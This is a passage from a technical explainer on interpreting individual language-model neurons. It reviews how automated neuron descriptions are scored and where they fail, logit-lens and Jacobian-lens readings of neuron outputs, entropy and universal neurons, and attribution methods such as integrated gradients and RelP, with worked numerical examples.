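On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions averaged a score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human expert's. The expert saw the same passages and could revise a description after seeing its score. However, the expert wrote only about three versions per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the whole procedure than for the explainer's skill at writing a single description.

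The choice of simulator also greatly affects the scores. When Choi and colleagues rescored the descriptions with a larger Llama model that had no special training for the task, the automated ones averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but their average fell by more than a third. The fine-tuned simulator may simply be better at the task. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have learned links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't recognize. Either way, an average score is hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it.

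For the same reason, the gap between 0.151 and 0.61 doesn't measure progress since 2023. The two projects also used different subject models and text. Still, the pattern across layers is encouraging, because later layers are not always harder to describe. In GPT-2 XL, scores tended to fall with depth, but in Llama they fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again.

Choi and colleagues calculated each score on the 20 held-out passages that activated the neuron most strongly, plus five random ones. A high score therefore mostly reflects how well the description fits strong activations. They also found neurons that had descriptions about the Bible but were active on unrelated text.

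### High scores and wrong descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested whether 300 descriptions from the GPT-2 XL project were true, choosing them at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They treated each as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

The claim that a neuron fires on everything that fits a description, and on nothing else, needs two tests. To test the first part, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron fired on them. To test the second, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the description. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones.

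On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions (the precision), and the descriptions fit 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions clearly contain information, but they are wrong too often to use as definitions. One neuron for "color-related words" fired in a sentence about violet and pink but not on "magenta". Another, for days of the week, did not fire on "Thursday" but fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

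Among these 300 descriptions, higher simulation scores didn't go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). All the simulation scores were 0.8 or above, and this narrow range makes a relationship harder to detect. The test also counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the errors may involve activations too weak to matter much.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring set has five of the neuron's top passages, which all contain "2000", and five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is

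1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

In the other 99.5% of cases, the scoring set contains no example that reveals the mistake, so the description can get a perfect score. The test sentences that Huang and colleagues wrote from the description would include "2001" about half the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described concepts had a causal role in the model's behavior. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and found no single neuron that could change the answer in this way.

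They then swapped groups of neurons. Groups chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions and scores did about as well as random groups on most tasks, and modestly better for numbers. Groups chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words best accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So some neurons had the expected influence, but the descriptions were little help in finding them.

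The causal test goes beyond what Bills and colleagues claimed, since their descriptions only cover when a neuron fires. If hundreds of neurons carry the same information, changing one of them would have little effect, even if its description is accurate. The results count more against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit than against using them to summarize what makes a neuron fire. They also come from GPT-2 XL, which doesn't have gated neurons.

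### Sanity checks for description scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned this kind of failure into a general test of scoring methods. It begins with an imaginary neuron that fires on pets, and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table shows how four descriptions score on three measures. The last measure, intersection over union, is the number of images that both fit the description and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do either.

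| Description | Firing images that fit (recall) | Fitting images that fire (precision) | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog". Only intersection over union gives "pet" the highest score by itself.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the same two tests on 18 scoring methods, starting each time with a correct set of labels marking the inputs that fit a neuron's description. In the missing-labels test, they erased half of the positive labels at random, which made the description too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding false ones at random, which made it too broad. A sound method should score the altered labels lower than the correct ones. The table shows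 how often some of the methods did so, averaged over neurons in vision and language models.

| Scoring method | Score fell when too narrow | Score fell when too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

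Correlation is one of the best methods when the inputs are a uniform random sample. With a top-and-random sample, it often fails to detect that a description is too broad. Most neuron scores, including those of Bills and of Choi, have this problem because they use top-and-random samples. The problem also appeared with neurons whose correct descriptions were already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, on a scale where guessing scores close to 0 and ranking every correct description above every wrong one scores 1.

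Scoring every token, as Bills and Choi did, may help a little. A passage that strongly activates the neuron usually has many tokens on which it doesn't fire, and a description that wrongly predicts firing on those tokens scores lower. But testing only on such passages still can't distinguish a neuron that responds to tennis from one that responds to sport in general.

Most of the failures occur because neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one input in a thousand, a description that matches no inputs is 99.9% accurate. Balanced accuracy, which gives firing and non-firing inputs equal weight, fixes that problem but often fails to detect that a description is too broad. If a description matches a thousandth of all inputs and the neuron fires on only half of those, the false matches barely lower the score because the description correctly excludes nearly all the other non-firing inputs.

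Human evaluation doesn't automatically avoid these problems. In most crowdsourced studies, people see only the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the neuron's description fits them. This effectively measures only recall, and *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues) calls the results unreliable.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. It shows only that a method can detect random changes to the labels, so a high-scoring description may still be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, which makes the tests more relevant to the mistakes explainers make.

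### Goodfire's tests on Qwen

In the newest results, Tigges and colleagues described neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B using research agents, which are language models that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. The team reports that a judge model given only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when tested against random text.

This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative, but random text is an easy contrast. Suppose a neuron fires on tennis and its description is "sport". Few random passages are about any sport, so the judge would do almost as well with "sport" as with "tennis". It would find it much harder to tell tennis passages from football passages using that description. If the test used equal numbers of firing and random passages, the 95% is a balanced accuracy, which is poor at detecting overly broad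 descriptions.

*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) reports a similar ceiling in a measure of how well ten neurons in an image model separated pictures of their concept from other pictures. All ten scored almost exactly 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so the measure couldn't rank them. This was partly because Bocini had picked neurons known to be selective. Avrahamy and colleagues also use an easy contrast in one of their tests, where a description passes if 40 texts written to fit it activate the neuron significantly more, on average, than 40 neutral texts.

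An accuracy of 95% would also be less useful on ordinary text, where a given neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose it fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both firing and non-firing passages. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 that make the neuron fire, but also 49,950 that don't, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would make it fire. Such a judge could confirm that a description is on the right subject, but it couldn't replace running the model to find out when the neuron fires.

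Tigges and colleagues also had a model simulate activations token by token. They removed a neuron's contribution, which damaged the subject model's predictions, and then substituted the simulated activations. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The test resembles the ablation score of Bills and colleagues, and it is more informative than correlation because it measures the effect on the subject model.

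The 73% figure applies only to the range in which a neuron's activation is high. Neurons in this model have most of their influence in that range, but the figure is weak evidence of how well a description predicts lower activations. The figure is also a share of the recoverable increase in loss rather than the total increase. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, then recovering 73% of the 0.008 would undo about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase.

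The text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus is evidence that the description captures something that strongly drives the neuron, since a vague description would have been little help in writing it. But it doesn't show that the description covers everything that makes the neuron fire. If a neuron responds to all cats and most strongly to black ones, text written from the description "black cats" might produce a record activation even though the description misses most of what the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations that generate inputs from a description are biased toward such narrow descriptions, because the inputs never include the cases that the description leaves out.

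A description that is too broad can still pass the test of telling firing passages from random text, and one that is too narrow can still pass the test of writing new text that makes the neuron fire. Doing well on both is therefore better evidence for a description than doing well on one. Neither test includes near misses, such as "Thursday" for the neuron that fired on "Wednesday", and adding them would be the most useful improvement.

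It isn't clear how much the agents contribute. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent for sparse autoencoder features that could test hypotheses, steer the model and revise its descriptions. The agent only matched the scores of Delphi, EleutherAI's simpler automated pipeline, and human experts scored below both. The extra experiments may have added little, but some of Delphi's descriptions were wrong or unreadable, so the scores may also have missed real improvements.

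Some tests don't involve predicting activations. The intruder test, as *DUNE* (2026) defines it, checks whether the passages that activate a unit have something in common by asking a language-model judge to find the one passage that doesn't belong with four that activate the unit. But annotators also found the top sentences for random directions in BERT orderly, so a good result wouldn't prove that the unit has a meaningful role in the model.

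### Faults a reader can check for

A description is too broad if it covers text on which the neuron doesn't fire. For example, if a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, even though it fits all of the neuron's top passages. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Leo Gao with first noticing this fault in their descriptions and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. A researcher can check for this fault by writing sentences that fit the description but differ from the top passages, such as "the bus stop" or "stop here", and running the model on them. Random text isn't enough, because it contains too few such sentences.

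A description is too narrow if the neuron also fires on text the description doesn't cover, as with the Bible neurons. This is common for polysemantic neurons, whose descriptions may cover only one of several causes of firing. The best places to look for the other causes are passages from the middle of the activation range and from other corpora. In vision models, Oikarinen and Weng found that existing descriptions did poorly in simulation. Their own method, which combines several weighted concepts, scored more than three times as high and found roles that a single label would miss. In language models, Avrahamy and colleagues report that in direct comparisons, descriptions based on a neuron's weights won two to three times as often as descriptions based on its activations.

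Vague wording can make it impossible to tell whether a description is too broad or too narrow. Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions contain "related to". One of their examples is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Anyone testing such a description should decide what it covers before looking at the activations, because afterwards it is easy to interpret doubtful cases in the description's favor.

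A description of a gated neuron may also cover only one pole. The score is unlikely to reveal this, because a scoring set made of the strongest positive passages and a few random ones contains few strongly negative activations. A description of the "east coast" neuron from the previous section could score highly without mentioning the Pacific Northwest. A reader can check whether the source describes each sign separately, as Choi and colleagues do, and then look up the most negative passages. If the records contain only positive activations, someone has to run the model again to find the passages that produce negative ones.

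## Reading what a neuron adds to the output

Descriptions written from activation records leave out what a neuron does once it fires. The neuron's output vector shows part of this effect, and a researcher can study the vector without running any text through the model.

### The logit lens

The simplest method is to multiply the neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call this vocabulary projection or the logit lens. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to individual neurons throughout two models.

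If e is the unembedding's row for a token, v is the neuron's output vector and a is its activation, the neuron changes that token's logit by

a × (e · v)

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the neuron's output vector is (0.4, 0.2).

| Token | Unembedding row | Score (e · v) | Logit change at activation 2 | Logit change at activation −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (2, 1) | 1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
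| coffee | (2, 0) | 0.8 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| river | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | (0, −1) | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

An activation of 2 multiplies the odds of "tea" against "river" by e², or about 7.4, and an activation of −2 divides them by the same factor. Both ends of a gated neuron's token list are therefore worth reading, because a negative activation promotes the lowest-scoring tokens.

To find out whether real token lists make sense, Geva and colleagues sampled ten output vectors per layer from GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked for patterns among each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens, and a pattern had to cover at least four of them. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fit a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%. The lists therefore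 contain information, though most of GPT-2's top tokens fit no pattern. The students saw the tokens without context, so they probably missed some patterns. Projecting the output of a whole layer worked worse than projecting single neurons. With stopwords and punctuation left out, only 12% of the top tokens for GPT-2's layer outputs fit a pattern.

A sensible list of top tokens could still be a poor guide to what the neuron does, but Geva and colleagues also tested the effect of changing activations. They picked by hand ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while the model continued prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Doing the same with ten neurons that an automatic grader had picked as merely non-toxic reduced it only to 52.7%, so the meaning of the tokens seems to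 matter. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Why the logit lens works poorly in early layers

The logit lens measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in the last layer has no other effect, apart from its influence on the final normalization. But an early neuron's output vector becomes part of the input to every later layer, and those layers can cancel it or add something quite different in response.

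Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, estimated how often this matters. They trained a 405-million-parameter model three times and classified every neuron by its effects on the logits and on later layers. About one neuron in twelve moved the logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest ones, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the network. About seven in ten of all neurons acted mainly by changing the input to later neurons. These shares depend on the chosen cutoff, since a lower one would have counted more neurons as moving the logits, and the models are small and ungated. But the concentration in the last layers fits Geva's 2020 study of key-value memories, where matches with the next word appeared almost only in higher layers.

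Early neurons can have effects that a token list doesn't show. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses only GPT-2's weights to rank neurons by how strongly their output vectors feed into five of its induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text. Replacing the activations of the top 1,000 neurons with their averages removed 19.5% of the model's gain from repetition, compared with 0.1% for random sets of neurons from the same layers. The top 100 accounted for less than 1%, so the influence is spread over hundreds of neurons.

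Token lists from early layers sometimes make sense. Geva and colleagues found patterns in every layer, and early projections have a clearer meaning in models that use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. A list of drinks in layer 3 is decent evidence that the neuron has something to do with drinks, but weak evidence that it makes the model more likely to output "tea".

### The Jacobian lens

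In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This method takes the later layers into account.

Suppose one nudges the residual stream slightly at some layer and token. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final residual stream, both at that token and at later ones. For small nudges the relationship is roughly linear, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. The J-lens averages this matrix over a thousand prompts:

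J = average of (change in final residual stream ÷ change in residual stream at this layer)

The average covers every starting position in each prompt and, for each one, that position and all later ones. Each layer has one matrix J. To read a neuron, one multiplies its output vector v by J before applying the unembedding, so a token's score becomes e · (Jv) instead of e · v.

In the example above, suppose that later layers on average replace the vector (0.4, 0.2) with (−0.2, 0.4). The score for "tea" falls from 1.0 to 0, and the score for "river" rises from 0 to 1.0. The logit lens would list words about drinks for a neuron that in practice promotes "river".

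The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so it ignores the effect of the remaining layers. It predicts the next token, while the J-lens also includes anything the model might output later in the passage. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, applying the J-lens to its residual stream gave words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

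The averaging is meant to separate a vector's general tendency from its role in one particular prompt. But if a neuron promotes a word in half of its contexts and suppresses it in the other half, the two effects can cancel, and the J-lens will show neither. A strongly firing neuron may also push the residual stream too far for a linear approximation to be accurate. In addition, the lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens.

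*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens therefore extends the readable part of a model toward the middle, but the earliest neurons remain about as hard to interpret as before. The paper mostly studies the whole residual stream. Shone and Dunlap later used the J-lens on individual neurons, including the "John" neuron.

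### Splitting a neuron's weights with ROTATE

Both lenses give a single ranking for each vector, so a polysemantic neuron's ranking may mix several concepts, or the strongest concept may hide the others. ROTATE, a method Avrahamy and colleagues published in April 2026, is meant to separate these concepts.

The method relies on a statistic called kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to average. Avrahamy and colleagues compared random neurons in Llama-2-7B with neurons from the same layers that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones. A direction with high kurtosis is therefore a reasonable candidate for representing a single concept.

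ROTATE starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors, w, and turns it into a nearby vector v whose token scores have higher kurtosis. It does this by minimizing

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. Without the cosine term, the search could settle on a clear concept unrelated to the neuron. After finding one direction, called a vocabulary channel, the program masks the tokens that stand out most in it and searches again, 50 times in all. The procedure uses only weights, so no choice of corpus can bias the search.

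Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of 100 random neurons in each of four layers, using two measures. Faithfulness is the share of channels whose descriptions pass the test from the previous section, in which matching texts must activate the neuron more than neutral ones. To measure completeness, they gave a judge model a text that activates the neuron and five descriptions, one from the matching channel and four from other neurons, and asked it to pick the right one. The SAE column gives the better of two baselines.

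| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | SAE | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | SAE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

ROTATE outperforms the SAE baseline in every comparison, but these results don't compare neurons with SAEs in general. The SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, and the baseline uses the SAE features that best align with a neuron's weights. Three of the four faithfulness scores are below 0.6, so many channels have descriptions that fail a fairly easy test.

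These scores are for the gate vector, on the neuron's input side. The output side needs a different test, because a firing neuron adds its entire output vector, including every channel, whatever made it fire. Avrahamy and colleagues inserted the output vector into a prompt that gets the model to put a vector into words, then removed one channel from the vector and repeated the test. The removed channel's tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. So the channels are separable parts of the vector. The test doesn't measure how much each channel affects the model's predictions on ordinary text.

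### Comparing input and output weights

Another approach is to examine how a neuron's output relates to its input, without using the vocabulary. Gerstner and Schütze calculated the cosines between the gate, up and output vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models. They sorted the neurons into six classes, treating a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeded 0.5.

| Up and output vectors | Gate lines up with output | Gate doesn't line up with output |
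|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite directions | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Roughly perpendicular | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron might have a gate that opens when a verb is likely to come next, and up and output vectors that both point toward "review". When the gate is open and the residual stream already leans toward "review", the neuron adds more of it. If the stream leans away from "review", the up value is negative and the neuron pushes the stream further away. A conditional depletion neuron would do the reverse in both cases. The classes don't depend on the sign of the cosine between the gate and output vectors, because that sign is arbitrary.

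In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fell into one of the five classes other than orthogonal output, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between the up and output vectors was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that the late ones remove information not needed for the next prediction. They based this hypothesis on geometry and had not yet tested it with ablations.

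They also noticed that the gate and up vectors are usually close to perpendicular, even when both seem to detect the same concept. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). Using two different vectors makes the neuron more selective, since the input has to match both before the neuron adds its output vector strongly.

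Ungated models show a different pattern. Oh and colleagues found that in their 405-million-parameter models, 83% of neurons had output vectors pointing against the direction that activates them, compared with half before training. To check that training had created this pairing, they shuffled the output vectors among a layer's neurons partway through training and then let it continue. The output vectors shifted toward ones that suited their new neurons' inputs, while the input weights barely changed. It is still unexplained why most neurons' outputs oppose their inputs. Researchers shouldn't assume that claims about which layers enrich and which deplete in GPT-2 hold for Llama.

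### Neurons that change the model's confidence

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium's last layer with some of the largest weights in the model but almost no effect on any token's logit. This was odd because training penalizes large weights and a last-layer neuron can influence only the logits. They proposed that the neuron works through the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding.

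LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, it changes no logit directly, but it raises the standard deviation. LayerNorm then scales down everything else in the stream, which shrinks the differences between logits. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the logits changes these to 67%, 24% and 9%, so the ranking stays the same but the probability is more spread out. Researchers call these neurons entropy neurons, after the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is.

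Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) confirmed the mechanism with an ablation in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They set a neuron in GPT-2 Small's last layer to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, which is the total effect. Then they repeated the ablation while holding LayerNorm's standard deviation at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. For example, if the total effect is 0.010 and the direct effect is 0.002, 80% of the neuron's influence goes through LayerNorm.

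For 100 random neurons, the direct effect was about the same as the total effect. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was substantially smaller than the total, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. The unembedding maps about a dozen of 768 directions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons' output vectors lay almost entirely within those directions. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

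Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small fires when text repeats itself. When researchers gave the model a 100-token passage twice and held this neuron at its earlier average activation during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron normally keeps the model from becoming too sure that the repetition will continue, which raises the loss slightly when the model is right but lowers it much more when the model is wrong.

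An entropy neuron's list of top tokens looks like any other neuron's, because some tokens always rank highest. Only the size of the scores distinguishes it, so a tool that shows ranks without scores can mislead users.

The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons act on the logits directly, but a list of 30 tokens poorly summarizes a small shift across the whole vocabulary. One such neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the predictions closer to ordinary word frequencies, because the model otherwise overpredicts common words.

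### Which neurons recur across training runs

A kind of neuron is more likely to have a real function if it appears every time someone trains a model. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each and looked for pairs of neurons in different models whose activations rose and fell together. As a baseline, they did the same with randomly rotated axes.

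A neuron counted as universal if its average correlation with its best matches exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. The threshold is arbitrary, and two models could distribute the same function across their neurons differently. Still, nearly all neurons fell below the threshold even though the models shared an architecture and training data, which is close to the easiest possible test. A catalogue of one model's neurons will mostly not apply to another model.

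The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Many fire on a single word, and for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet there is a neuron that fires on that letter and on tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, a position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic. Grouping neurons by what they do, instead of by when they fire, gives a second set of families:

- Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and leave most others alone.
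- Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set.
- Partition neurons split the vocabulary, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest.
- Entropy neurons change the model's confidence.
- Attention deactivation neurons make an attention head put its attention on the first token of the text, where there is little to pick up, which effectively turns the head off.

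Researchers can identify the first three families automatically from the shape of the logit lens score distribution. Prediction neurons become common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. This corrects, for those last layers, Geva and colleagues' earlier conclusion that feed-forward layers build predictions mainly by promoting tokens.

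### When the firing description and the output reading disagree

A description of a neuron as firing before years and a token list showing that it makes years less likely can both be correct. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. They guess that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many promoting and suppressing neurons together produce a well-calibrated estimate. It is sensible to record both facts, as in "fires where a year is likely, lowers the probability of years", because the label "year neuron" omits the neuron's effect on the output.

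A neuron's description and its token list can also disagree because the reader is looking at the wrong thing. The most common mistake is probably getting the sign wrong, since a description of a gated neuron's negative pole should be compared with the bottom of its token list. If the signs match, the next thing to check is the layer. In the first half of a model, a mismatch means little because the neuron may act almost entirely through later layers. The J-lens is a better guide there than the logit lens, if the J-lens is readable at all. In the last layers, very small token scores combined with a long output vector suggest an entropy neuron.

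Weights are also an unreliable guide to when a neuron fires, so activation records should take precedence on that question. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer has very similar gate and up vectors, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and up values to have the same sign most of the time. In their records, however, 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate value and a negative up value. In the strongest of those cases, the next word was usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead", which a reader would not have guessed from a list headed by "again".

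To measure what a neuron does, researchers can take passages on which it fires, replace its activation with its average, and see which tokens become more or less likely. Neither the description nor the token list measures this. If "again" becomes less likely after the replacement, the token list was right about those passages. If other tokens change instead, the list should not go into the neuron's description.

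## Attributing one output to individual neurons

Descriptions and token lists summarize what a neuron tends to do across many passages. To explain why a model gave a particular answer, a researcher has to find which of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons mattered for that answer.

Activation patching measures a neuron's effect directly, by changing its activation at one token, running the model again and seeing how the answer changes. The prompt "The secretaries near the cars" has six tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, counting the start-of-text marker, which makes about 2.8 million activations, and each would need its own run. Attribution methods estimate all these effects together. They use the backward pass, the procedure used in training to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in any number inside the model. Each neuron gets an attribution score at each token, and sorting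 the scores gives a ranked list.

### Choosing a target and a baseline

The target is the number that the scores should explain. Many studies use the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Neurons that promote verbs in general raise both logits, so their effects on the difference mostly cancel out, and neurons that affect the choice between singular and plural get the high scores. If the target were just the logit of the model's answer, a neuron that raises every logit equally would get a high score without changing any probability.

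The baseline is the activation at which we count a neuron's contribution as zero. The usual choices are zero, the neuron's average activation, and its activation on a contrasting prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on "The secretaries near the cars", 4.9 on "The secretary near the cars" and 4.8 on average. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are invented.) The neuron gets credit for all 5 units if the baseline is zero, 0.2 if it is the average, and 0.1 if it is the activation on the contrasting prompt. A contrasting prompt is best for isolating what changed the output, but many outputs worth explaining have no obvious prompt to contrast with.

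### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution score multiplies the change in activation by the gradient:

score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, a′ is the baseline, m is the target, and the gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes with a. With a baseline of zero, the score is activation times gradient. When the baseline comes from a contrasting prompt, the method is called attribution patching, because it approximates activation patching. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons.

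This score is exact only if the target rises in a straight line as the activation grows. Integrated gradients (IG) handles curves by averaging the gradient over the whole range:

score = (a − a′) × (average of ∂m/∂a between a′ and a)

Suppose a neuron's activation a is 3, its baseline is 0, and the logit difference is m = 2a / (1 + a). This function saturates (flattens out) as a grows.

| Activation | Logit difference | Gradient |
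|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 |

Setting the neuron to zero would lower the logit difference by 1.5. Activation times gradient gives a score of 3 × 0.125 = 0.375, a quarter of the true effect, because it uses the gradient at 3, where the curve is nearly flat. The average gradient between 0 and 3 is 0.5, so integrated gradients gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

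A program can average over only a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced steps up to 3, the estimate in this example is 1.25, and with a hundred it is 1.47. Each step takes another backward pass. Integrated gradients also has several versions for neurons inside a model, which can give different scores. Some move the neuron's own activation from the baseline to its real value, as here, while others move the prompt's token vectors and let all the neurons change together.

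### RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposed relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass and is more accurate on nonlinear functions. Arora and colleagues developed the same method concurrently and applied it to individual neurons.

RelP runs the model forward as usual. In the backward pass, it holds several quantities constant at the values they had on this prompt.

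| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | The number it divides by stays fixed |
| SiLU(z) | The factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which multiplies z, stays fixed |
| Attention | The weights on the other tokens stay fixed |
| Gate value times up value | The gradient is halved |

In the example above, the logit difference is a multiplied by 2 / (1 + a). This factor shrinks as the activation grows, much as it would under normalization. RelP would fix the factor at 0.5, its value when a is 3, and give a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The score matches the logit difference exactly because the example has a single neuron and a baseline of zero, but in a real model RelP is an approximation.

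The halving keeps credit from doubling each time it passes through a gated layer. For the gated neuron from the first section, with gate vector (1, 0), up vector (0.5, −1) and input (2, −1), the gate and up values are both 2. The fixed SiLU factor is about 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 2, or about 3.52. Multiplying each input component by its gradient gives 5.28 and 1.76. Their sum is 7.04, twice the activation, because the input enters the product through both the gate and the up vector. Halving the gradient gives 2.64 and 0.88, which add up to 3.52.

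Fixing these quantities also hides some real effects. The entropy neurons from the previous section change the model's confidence through the final normalization, which RelP holds constant, so they should get almost no credit for their main effect. The same applies to neurons that switch off an attention head by changing where it attends. So a low RelP score is weaker evidence that a neuron doesn't matter than a high score is that it does.

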